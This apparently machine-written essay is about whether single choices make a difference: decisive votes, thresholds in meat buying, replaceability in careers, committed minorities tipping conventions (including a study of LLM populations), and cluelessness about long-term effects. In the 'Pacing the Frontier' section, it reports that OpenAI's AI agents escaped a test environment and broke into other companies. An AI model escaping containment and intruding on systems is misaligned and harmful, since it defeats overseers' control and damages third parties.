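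Brennan's model treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin weighted 50.5% toward one side. In a large electorate, the result hardly ever strays far from 50.5%. Even with only a million voters, the standard deviation of the vote share is a twentieth of a percentage point. A fair coin then gives a 1 in 1,250 chance of a tie, while the weighted coin gives about 1 in 6.5 × 10²⁴, because a tie is ten standard deviations from the expected result. The model can therefore make a vote look far too powerful or far too weak, depending on a bias of half a percentage point that no pollster could measure.

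Barnett objects that the model leaves almost no chance of an upset. Even with 500,000 voters, it gives a candidate with 49.5% support less than one chance in a trillion of winning. Voters respond to the same news and economy, and pollsters miss the same kinds of people, so forecasts err in the same direction on many votes. A forecaster who knows this has a much wider curve, so f stays well above zero. In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), Brennan called Barnett's paper great and observed that people now generally use the estimates of Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan.

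Barnett also found a minimum chance of one vote being decisive that doesn't depend on a detailed forecast. Suppose the weaker of two candidates has at least a 10% chance of winning, and that when favourites lose, they come within ten percentage points of the winner at least half the time. The favourite then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. In an electorate of a million, that range contains 50,000 possible results. A tie is closer to what the polls predicted than the other results in the range. If it is at least as likely as any of them, its chance is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In general, if the weaker candidate's chance of winning is u and the electorate has N voters, a vote has at least a 10u/N chance of being decisive.

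The condition about narrow defeats seems to hold. Favourites lost twelve US Senate races between 2010 and 2018, and in eleven of them they came within ten points. In *Casting the decisive vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord used very weak assumptions to reach a similar lower bound, near 1/N, on the chance that one vote decides an election. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, a critical reply to Barnett, still grants that he has shown the usual dismissal of voting to be much too hasty. These arguments don't apply to voters in safe seats, where the weaker candidate may have no serious chance.

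Gelman argues that one vote can matter even if, as skeptics often object, lawyers and officials decide very close elections, because that vote can trigger the recount or lawsuit. Suppose a court becomes steadily more likely to side with a candidate as her lead grows. Each extra vote then raises her chance of winning by less than it would in an exact tie, but it does so over a much wider range of results. These two differences roughly cancel out, so the overall chance that one vote changes the outcome stays about the same.

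Daniel Lakeland, one of Gelman's readers, argued that fraud is worse, because cheats would push close results away from a tie. But one vote could still decide the election, only at a different margin. If cheats can secretly add 5,000 votes for one side, the other side needs an honest lead of 5,000, and in an electorate of 100 million such a lead is almost exactly as likely as a tie. Lakeland's objection would hold only if cheats could overturn any honest lead, in which case elections would decide nothing.

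Some people accept the arithmetic but say that a sensible person ignores a one-in-a-million chance. Barnett answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A nuclear reactor has many components, and each might have a one-in-a-million chance on any given day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored chances of that size would soon face a catastrophe. The comparison works well for a voter who considers all the elections in which people like her have to decide whether to vote. It doesn't oblige everyone to vote. In a comment under *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman limits the claim that voting is rational to high-stakes elections that people expect to be close.

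### Buying one chicken

A similar argument applies to purchases. Suppose a shop orders chickens in cases of 25. Most purchases don't change what the shop orders, but every twenty-fifth one leads it to order another case. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold since its last order has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the shop's orders, so buying one chicken adds one on average.

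Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have used versions of this threshold argument to conclude that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because of its expected consequences. In Norcross's version, the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and it then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cut, and so spares an average of 25 birds a year, the same number that person used to eat.

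Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that the argument assumes we know nothing about where the thresholds are. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could in principle add 5,000 shirts, and if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so, it would add one shirt on average. But sales stay far below 18,000, and if they follow a normal curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, a purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average.

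Buying a T-shirt from Richard is like voting in a safe state, and Budolfson also makes the comparison with elections. The expected effect of one purchase or vote depends on how likely the total is to fall right at a threshold.

Budolfson thinks meat buyers are in the same position. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that expires and becomes dog food or animal feed. He argues that this slack need not be large, as long as it is reliably there at each stage between the customer and the farm. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based on their land, the price of feed and the money available, and may respond to bad prices by feeding the herd less. Those who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one shopper moved the price of cattle by a cent, he says, the size of herds would hardly change.

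This shows that logic alone cannot prove that one purchase equals one animal. Whether it does in practice depends on what happens to unsold stock. Richard wastes one more shirt whenever a customer stays away, and he never learns from it. A shop that keeps 40 spare chickens in a cold store and replaces them as they sell is different. Over a year, it orders as many chickens as it sells and throws away. If it throws away about the same number either way, each chicken a customer doesn't buy eventually means one fewer chicken ordered. The spare stock delays this effect and hides it from the customer.

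Waste also costs money, so a shop that threw away a quarter of its stock every month would have good reason to order less. Managers may not notice a single sale, but they base their orders on past sales, and a customer can't tell whether sales are near the point where the next order would change. Thousands of shops and farms also have different thresholds, so for a customer who can't see them, any purchase is roughly as likely as another to be the one that changes an order. The meat trade therefore looks more like an uncertain election than like Richard's basement.

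Another of Budolfson's examples is weaker. He holds that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce. But when demand falls, the generators on the grid spin very slightly faster, and control systems respond by cutting the generators' output. The effect of one house is far too small to trace, but that doesn't mean the average effect is close to zero.

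An online reply, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), asks how many willing people it would take to use up Budolfson's buffers. If all the willing people together would be too few, the group has no more reason to act than each member has, so what is best for one doesn't conflict with what is best for all. If they could succeed, each has some chance of being the person whose action makes the difference. The dilemma is useful but omits the case where a group is large enough to succeed if it acts together, yet each member has excellent evidence that the others won't join.

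### How much of the effect the market absorbs

Even where shops respond perfectly, buying one less chicken reduces the number raised by less than one, because lower demand reduces the price and other people then buy a little more. Economists measure these reactions with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases in response to the same rise, and is normally negative.

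Suppose a market sells 100 units and one buyer drops out, taking away one unit of demand. The price falls by x%. Producers cut output by e_s × x units, and other buyers take |e_d| × x units more. Together these must make up the missing unit, so x is 1/(e_s + |e_d|), and

fall in output = e_s/(e_s + |e_d|).

If e_s is 1 and e_d is −0.5, output falls by 1/1.5, or 0.67 units, and other people buy the remaining 0.33. If the number of cattle is fixed, as it may be on land with grazing permits, e_s is zero and output doesn't fall at all. Budolfson's ranchers are at this end of the range. At the other end, where producers can easily enter or leave the business, output falls by nearly the whole unit. Supply usually responds more over ten years than over one, because farmers have time to build new sheds or close old ones.

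In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much production falls when someone gives up an American animal product. They estimated that giving up one egg reduces production by 0.91 eggs. For each pound a person gives up, production falls by 0.76 pounds for chicken, 0.74 for pork, 0.69 for veal, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. Estimates of elasticities vary a good deal between studies, so the second decimal place means little. But the figure for chicken would be close to zero only if farmers barely responded to prices even in the long run.

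The formula describes how whole markets react to changes large enough for economists to observe. Applying it to one shopper requires the same further assumption as the threshold argument. If the industry responds to changes of 10,000 birds and ignores smaller ones, one bird still has the average effect, provided that the buyer doesn't know where the next threshold lies. This seems true of most shoppers, but it would not be true of a wholesaler who had seen the order book.

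### What happens if someone else would have done it

A person's impact in a job is what happens with them in it minus what would have happened otherwise. A nurse who treats a thousand patients a year may add fewer than a thousand treatments, because the clinic might have hired another nurse. Writers on choosing a career call this the problem of replaceability.

Suppose Maria is offered a post at a rural clinic, where she would treat 1,000 patients a year. If she declines, there is an 80% chance that the clinic hires the runner-up, who would treat 900, and a 20% chance that the post stays empty. The expected number of patients treated without her is 0.8 × 900, or 720, so taking the job adds an expected 280 patients a year.

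If Maria takes the post, the runner-up works somewhere else and adds, say, 150 treatments there. The clinic would have hired the runner-up only 80% of the time, so this adds an expected 120 treatments and brings the total to 400. But Maria could have taken a hospital job and added 250 treatments there, after allowing for her replacement, so choosing the clinic adds a net 150 a year. If the hospital job would have added 500, choosing the clinic would have meant 100 fewer treatments a year, even though Maria would have seen a thousand patients at the clinic.

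For a whole profession, the elasticity formula works in reverse. An extra person who wants to be a nurse pushes wages down slightly, so hospitals hire a few more nurses and some existing ones leave. Total employment rises by |e_d|/(e_s + |e_d|), where e_d and e_s now measure how employers and workers respond to wages. With the same values as before, each new entrant raises total employment by a third of a job. If employers can't fill their posts at a wage fixed by the government, each new entrant may raise it by nearly a whole job.

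People can also use replaceability to excuse harmful work. An engineer who designs an addictive gambling machine can say that someone else would have designed it. This may be true, but the engineer can't know who that would have been and has an interest in believing they would have done the job just as well. A replacement might have worked more slowly or been more willing to object. Someone who uses this excuse should also take less credit for good work that others would have done, but people rarely do.

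The effect of a gift depends on what other donors will do. If a charity is trying to raise $10,000 for a well and a foundation has promised to cover any shortfall, a $100 gift saves the foundation $100 and adds nothing to the well. Its effect is whatever the foundation does with that money. A gift is harder to replace when the charity could use far more than it receives, because without the gift some of the work wouldn't happen. A promise to match donations adds less than it seems to if the matching donor would have given the money anyway.

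Cases like the engineer's are a separate problem from tiny effects. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* classes them as pre-emption, where one act brings about a result that another act would otherwise have brought about. The designer's machine may have a large and obvious effect on gamblers, but the designer makes no difference to them if an equally good designer would have taken the job instead.

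### Acts that matter only together

Parfit discussed replaceability in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral arithmetic. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. Three people are on their way. You could be the fourth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place.

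If you divide the credit among the rescuers, you count as saving 25 miners by joining them on the platform and only ten people by leaving. Parfit, like the careful job-seeker, thought this was a mistake, because all 110 people survive if you leave and only the 100 miners survive if you stay.

Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself harms no one. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither makes a difference to whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

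Parfit considered effects too small for anyone to notice. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he couldn't detect, but together the pints relieve terrible thirst. Parfit argued that each person should pour, partly because a man's pain can lessen by an amount he doesn't notice, and partly because of what the group does together.

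The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that such acts must make a difference. In a passage that Budolfson quotes, he observes that the total effect of many people cheating on their gas use is the sum of the effects of each successive act of cheating. If the total is a calamity, at least one of those acts must have made things worse. Someone who can't tell which act it will be can use the average effect as an estimate for their own.

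Julia Nefsky objects to relying on expected consequences when there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful, according to the introduction to Howard Nye's chapter in *Re-defining Sustainability*. There may be no exact drop of water at which a man stops being very thirsty, just as there is no exact hair whose loss makes someone bald. If so, a single drop may not change how well off he is, although a thousand drops clearly do. Nye defends the expected-consequences approach against her. He has a good case wherever the harm comes in units that people can count, such as chickens or votes, because the total can't change by ten unless some acts change it. The case is less clear for thirst and pain, although Parfit's idea that pain can lessen without anyone noticing may be enough to make the calculation work there too.

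Nefsky's own proposal, in *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. An act can help, she argues, if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act in this way. Pouring a pint into the cart can therefore help while the cart might still leave half empty, but not once it is overflowing.

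This explains why someone might have a reason to join in even if no single contribution changes the result. But it doesn't mean that the person's contribution makes the outcome more likely, and it doesn't settle how strong the reason is. The strength matters when someone with one pint of water could either contribute it or give it to a man lying nearby and see him drink it.

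## How do small groups and small states change what larger ones do?

A shopper who gives up chicken can have some effect alone, but someone who starts calling a spoon a "flim" has none unless enough others take up the word. If they do, everyone else has to learn it. Greetings, dress, spelling and some moral rules work in much the same way. People follow them because others do, so a convention can seem fixed for a long time and then change within a few years. Researchers have tried to work out how large a part of a group must hold to one practice, without yielding to the majority, to cause such a change. They call this part a committed minority.

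### How a minority overturns a convention

Suppose people meet in random pairs and both gain if they use the same name for something. Everyone uses name A until a few people start using B and never stop. Each of the others uses whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners, and tosses a coin if the two are tied.

If 15% of the group is committed to B, the chance that more than six of someone's last 12 partners were committed to B is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% is committed, it is about 1 in 70. People who meet that many committed partners switch to B for a while, so others encounter B more often and become more likely to switch too. Once more than half the group uses B, choosing B matches more partners than choosing A, and people switch even without an unusual run of partners.

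Let c be the committed share, x the share of the whole group using B, and g(x) the probability that someone's last 12 partners lead them to choose B. The group comes to rest when

x = c + (1 − c) × g(x).

If c is 20%, a group that starts with A comes to rest with x at about 21%, which means the minority has won over fewer than 2% of the others. When c passes about 24%, this resting point disappears and the only one left is x = 100%. Near the threshold, one more committed person can be enough for a minority that had won over almost no one to win over everyone.

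In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people recruited online, whom they divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, gaining money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

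In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and the old name survived. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary players in each group switched. One of the groups that switched had just one more confederate than a group that didn't.

The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in these groups was around 21% to 25%. Centola and colleagues also estimated that players took about 12 past rounds into account, and calculated a threshold of 24.3% for a large population, which is very close to the result of the equation above.

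They stress that 25% is not a universal figure. The threshold is lower if people have shorter memories, and depends on how people learn. Andrea Baronchelli's *The emergence of consensus* describes one of the simplest models of copying, in which a single committed individual can lead everyone else. In the simulations reported in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new practice never spread from a minority below 19% and always spread quickly from one above 25%. Between those figures, the speed depended on the mix of people in the rest of the population.

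### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a similar game played by copies of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, instead of people. In each round, two copies each had to pick a letter from a list. According to the prompt, each would gain 100 points if the letters matched and lose 50 if they didn't. The prompt also listed the copy's last few results but didn't mention the wider group. Populations of 24 copies nevertheless agreed on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

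To test the effect of committed minorities, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Copies with no history chose them about equally often, but groups tended to settle on M. With two of the four models, they did so in all 40 runs. The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always chose the other.

| Model | Committed copies needed to replace Q with M | Committed copies needed to replace M with Q |
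|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Llama 2 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations dropped Q without any committed copies, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two-thirds of the copies were committed to Q. So the size of the committed group may matter less than whether the rest were already inclined to switch.

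Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models developed conventions at all. When they showed the same prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled, most identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a choice that had worked. The models may therefore have been reproducing what their training data contained about such games. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models they questioned treated the game as one against a single opponent. A player following the textbook strategy would also stick to a convention that was working, so no minority could overturn it.

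The reply is convincing on that last point, but the models may not have been doing anything very sophisticated either. In one test, after a single round, copies of Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99% of the time if it had matched and switched 97% of the time if it hadn't, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that language models are still inconsistent and biased when researchers use them to simulate societies. The results are better evidence about groups of AI systems than about people.

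### When people care which side wins

Nobody in these experiments cared which name or letter won, but people do care about politics and religion, and may stick to their side even if it costs them money.

*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, showed how much group identity can matter. Around the 2020 US election, the researchers put Republicans and Democrats in separate groups to play a coordination game. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #. Others chose between two political images, and among these, every Republican group settled on a triumphant Trump and every Democratic group on a triumphant Biden. The researchers then changed the payoffs of some randomly chosen players so that these players would earn more by switching.

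The two versions of the game had the same incentives and differed only in the pictures on the buttons. With plain symbols, the change spread to most of the players whose payoffs had stayed the same, but with political images it didn't spread at all on average. Some players switched, others refused, and those groups kept losing money through disagreement until the game ended.

Political minorities usually face opponents who are just as committed. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* models a population with a committed group on each side. If one group is small enough, a somewhat larger opposing group can still tip everyone else to its side. But if the first group exceeds a critical size, it prevents tipping, and its opponents can win people over only gradually.

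Practices that people care about deeply sometimes collapse. Ehret and colleagues mention foot binding, which lasted for centuries in China and disappeared within a generation, partly because families stopped expecting others to require it of a bride. Campaigners have hoped to end female genital cutting in the same way. But if families were mainly doing what other families did, each community's cutting rate would be either high or low, and rates across 45 communities in Sudan did not show this sharp divide.

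### The Quakers and the slave trade

British Quakers in the 1780s were a committed minority. There were perhaps 20,000 of them in a population of more than eight million, and they could not sit in Parliament because they refused to swear oaths. Their share of the population, about a quarter of 1%, was a hundred times too small to tip the country the way Centola's confederates tipped their groups.

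Quakers had to convince one another to oppose the slave trade before they could campaign against it. Some Quaker merchants had traded in slaves, and many American Quakers owned them. After decades of argument by members such as John Woolman and Anthony Benezet, the Quakers' Yearly Meeting in London resolved in 1761 to disown members who took part in the trade. In 1783 Quakers sent Parliament a petition against the trade. Four years later, nine Quakers and three other men founded a committee to campaign for abolition. One of the three, the Anglican Thomas Clarkson, travelled the country collecting evidence from sailors, and William Wilberforce took up the cause in the House of Commons. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

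Historians disagree about whether Britain would have abolished the slave trade without the campaign against it. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the British West Indies were in economic decline, and that Britain gave up the trade when it no longer needed it. If Williams was right, the campaigners were pushing for a change that was already under way. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still large and profitable when Parliament ended it. Most historians now side with Drescher on the economics. That makes it more likely that the campaign mattered, but it doesn't show that the campaign needed the Quakers.

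Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) makes the strongest case that abolition was contingent. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this by making Britons worry about their empire's moral standing and giving them reasons to prove their virtue. On this account, a different outcome in America could have left Britain with no mass movement in the 1780s. The Quakers would have been just as committed, but they would have had much less public concern to draw on.

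Opposition to slavery also came from outside the Quakers. Granville Sharp, an Anglican, was fighting slavery in the English courts by the 1760s, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote against it in 1774. Enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 and eventually won their freedom. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. But these cases were not all fully independent of the Quakers. Wesley drew heavily on the writings of the Quaker Anthony Benezet, and the Danish government acted partly because it expected Britain to do the same.

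Britain would probably have abolished the slave trade without the Quakers, but later. In the trade's last years, British ships carried roughly 40,000 captives a year. If the Quakers brought abolition forward by ten years, and other countries' ships took half of the people British ships would have carried, the campaign spared about 200,000 people. Both assumptions are guesses, but even a small share of the credit could be a very large effect for a group of 20,000.

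### The island states and 1.5°C

Small island states produce well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so cutting their own would do almost nothing to slow climate change. In 1990 they formed an alliance, which now has 39 members. For years it pressed countries to limit global warming to 1.5°C, while larger countries preferred a limit of 2°C.

UN climate conferences decide by consensus because the countries never agreed on rules for voting. This gives a small state far more say than its population or economy would. In Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu and a few other countries refused to accept a deal that the leaders of about two dozen states had worked out, and the conference could only "take note" of it. A country that objects alone is much easier to overrule. In Cancún a year later, only Bolivia opposed the agreement, and the chair declared it adopted anyway.

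By the Paris climate conference in 2015, more than a hundred countries supported the small island states' call to limit warming to 1.5°C. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had assembled a "High Ambition Coalition" of rich and poor countries, which the United States and the European Union joined. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, the island states had to accept a statement that the agreement provided no basis for liability or compensation for climate damage.

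Without the islands, the agreement's wording would probably have kept the 2°C limit that the UN had adopted in Cancún. Other poor countries also wanted 1.5°C and might have fought for it, but the islands had made it their main demand and had worked on it the longest.

The island states' influence on the temperature is harder to judge. Each country sets its own targets under the agreement, and the targets proposed in Paris implied warming of roughly 3°C. But the conference also asked the UN's climate scientists for a report on 1.5°C. The report, published in 2018, found that meeting that limit would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. The British government's advisers relied on it when they recommended a target of net zero by 2050, which became law in 2019, and many other countries have set similar goals. So the islands probably caused some emissions cuts that would not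 otherwise have happened. They have not achieved the result they wanted, since 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 people that day, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

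The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It asks for the means to slow down, on the grounds that no company or country can do it alone. Gold's report for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down therefore overstates the request.

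Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI largely agrees. The company said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on how to do so.

The companies had reasons besides the letter to change their minds, and might have done so without it. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, and later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

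The letter and the companies' statements may also have had a common cause. The letter opened with more than 1,100 signatures, so it had presumably been circulating for some time, and people in the same offices already had the same worries. Some of the signatories also run the companies. Amodei, for example, did not need a petition to influence Anthropic, so the letter is only partly a case of a small group influencing a larger one.

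The letter showed publicly that many employees, including very senior ones, wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown. Officials and rival companies would otherwise have had to guess. The letter probably also explains why OpenAI published a statement on the subject when it did. But the July break-ins could also explain any later pause or agreement. Crediting the letter would require evidence that, for example, officials changed their plans because of it or a company made a commitment it had previously rejected.

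Far more people have signed other letters. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, had over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. No major government has imposed such a ban. The employees were fewer, but the companies depend on their skills and would struggle to replace them all at once. Even so, their letter didn't threaten a strike or resignations. An earlier letter from AI employees made more modest demands. Time reports that it asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to protect those who did. Each company could have agreed to this without waiting for its rivals.

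### The minorities nobody remembers

These cases are well known because they led to something, or looked as if they might. Suppose 1,000 small groups try to change their societies and 20 succeed. If historians write about all 20 successes but only five of the failures, their readers will see small groups succeed 80% of the time, when the true rate is 2%.

Commitment and organisation were not always enough for small groups to get what they wanted. The Quakers were at least as committed to pacifism as to abolition, and had been for longer, but Britain was at war with France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815. The island states proposed an international insurance scheme for sea-level rise in 1991 and did not get it.

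One way to avoid the problem is to count every attempt. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later observed that governments had hardly ever survived a campaign that involved 3.5% of the population at its peak, though Bahrain's did after 2011. But even this collection leaves out movements that never grew large enough for anyone to record, so it overstates a new group's chances.

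Laboratory experiments can include all the failures. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports on 54 small societies, most with 20 members. At first, everyone earned more from choosing blue than green, so blue became the norm. Over time, one player after another began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if they had all switched. But players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was highest for the first people to break with the norm.

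In their model, the share of people who must switch before it pays everyone else to follow is

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where b is the benefit of the new choice and p is the maximum penalty for failing to match. If b is 14% of p, the threshold is 43%. If it is 40% of p, the threshold falls to 30%. None of the six societies with a threshold of 43% abandoned blue, but all six with a threshold of 30% did. So did five of the six with a threshold of 23%. When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and only one society in six changed.

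Andreoni and colleagues also tried to help societies with the 43% threshold to switch colours. Five out of six switched when a poll let everyone say which colour they preferred. Only one out of six switched when players were shown more quickly what others were doing, apparently because players willing to switch could see how few others had done so. Across all nine versions of the experiment, 28 of the 54 societies changed, even though everyone in all 54 stood to gain eventually.

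### What the successful ones had going for them

The poll is perhaps the closest parallel to "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who privately favours slower development may say nothing because nobody else seems to agree, and a list of a thousand colleagues who agree changes that. Even with such a list, each company could still gain by racing ahead while the others waited, whereas the players in the experiment had no such temptation once everyone had switched.

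The island states instead had the advantage of a procedure that made their consent valuable. In the early Council of Ministers, Luxembourg's vote could not affect the outcome under the weighted majority rule, but it could have blocked any decision that required unanimity. Small states therefore benefit from paying attention to procedure and from finding allies so that a chair can't ignore them.

The abolitionists chose what Parliament would debate and supplied the evidence, though they had neither a veto nor enough votes to decide the outcome. They attacked the trade in slaves and left slavery itself for later, because a ban on the trade threatened fewer people's property. In 1806 they won a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Their legal expert, James Stephen, had designed it to look like a measure against France, so members of Parliament could vote for it without taking a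 position on the morality of the trade.

Requiring little of the majority also helped in Paris, where the phrase "pursuing efforts" bound nobody to a particular cut in emissions. This advantage has the best evidence behind it, because Andreoni and colleagues directly varied the costs and benefits of change and counted the societies that failed to change. It also limits what a small group can expect to achieve, since the changes that larger groups accept most easily are often those that require the least of them.

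Members of the minority can lose a lot by leading a change. In most cases, the players who led the way from blue to green would have earned more if nobody had switched, even when the change succeeded. They tended to be people who didn't mind risk and disliked conforming. Rewarding the earliest and most persistent switchers produced more of them in every society, but only three of the six societies changed, because change also required enough slightly less adventurous people to follow.

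## How long do the effects of ordinary choices last, and can they be foreseen?

Historians can still trace some effects of the campaign against the slave trade two centuries later. Most choices leave no record, but their effects do not necessarily die out. A drive to the supermarket may change who is alive in a hundred years, though the driver cannot know who those people will be.

### How a drive to the shops changes who is born

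The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that driving out to buy milk can change who is born. The trip slightly slows some people's journeys and speeds up others. If one of those people was going to conceive a child that day, the timing will shift a little. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. The couple will then have a different child, who may be no more like the one they would have had than a brother is like his sister.

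By their estimate, an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected, however slightly, 700,000 days of people's lives. One trip may not affect that many days, but the figure looks cautious. A 77-year life contains about 28,000 days, so if each person has one child on average, 700,000 days would include about 25 conceptions. Small delays also carry over, since a commuter who gets home later may go to bed later and have a slightly different next day. If the trip changes the timing of the rest of just one stranger's life, it alters about one conception on average.

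The new child will grow up to drive, marry and take a job that someone else would have had. If everyone has two children, one changed conception leads to 1,024 descendants ten generations later who would not otherwise have existed. All these people will also delay other people's journeys, which will change many more conceptions.

Some of the new people will do harm, and MacAskill and Mogensen use road accidents to suggest how much. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one motorist in 95 is involved in a fatal accident. Once the trip for milk has changed the identity of several hundred motorists, it will probably have led to a few deaths and prevented about as many.

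In a 2021 paper listed on PhilArchive, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that such effects are likely to dissipate quickly if chance events are everywhere. If physical chance helps decide which sperm reaches the egg, there is no particular child who would have been born had the driver stayed at home. The possible populations in 2200, and their probabilities, are much the same whether the driver goes or stays. If an effect is a difference in probabilities, the trip would have almost no effect by then, even though the people alive in 2200 might owe their existence to it.

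Nobody knows how often chance matters in this way. The people can also change while the broad pattern stays the same. Different commuters may produce a similar birth rate and traffic. MacAskill and Mogensen themselves play down the popular comparison with chaos theory, because chaotic systems are often disordered in their details but orderly on a large scale.

### Lenman's argument and Greaves's reply

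In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used these facts to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, in 100 BC, who destroys a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and nobody who saves a life today can rule out a similar outcome.

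MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* outline Lenman's argument that we are clueless about the consequences of what we do. Acts that affect who exists plausibly have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, obviously affect who exists, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concludes that a morality based on consequences can't guide us.

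The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that we can't dismiss an act's long-term effects by assuming that they fade or cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on an act grows from one generation to the next, which contradicts G. E. Moore's suggestion, and J. J. C. Smart's assertion, that the effects fade like ripples on a pond. Good and bad effects will also cancel only partly, not fully as others have hoped, because the total of many random steps tends to drift away from zero by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

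Suppose that helping a stranger saves one life for certain and also leads to 10,000 later events, each equally likely to save a life or to cost one. The later events will typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 lives, so the chance that helping turns out better than doing nothing is only about 50.4%.

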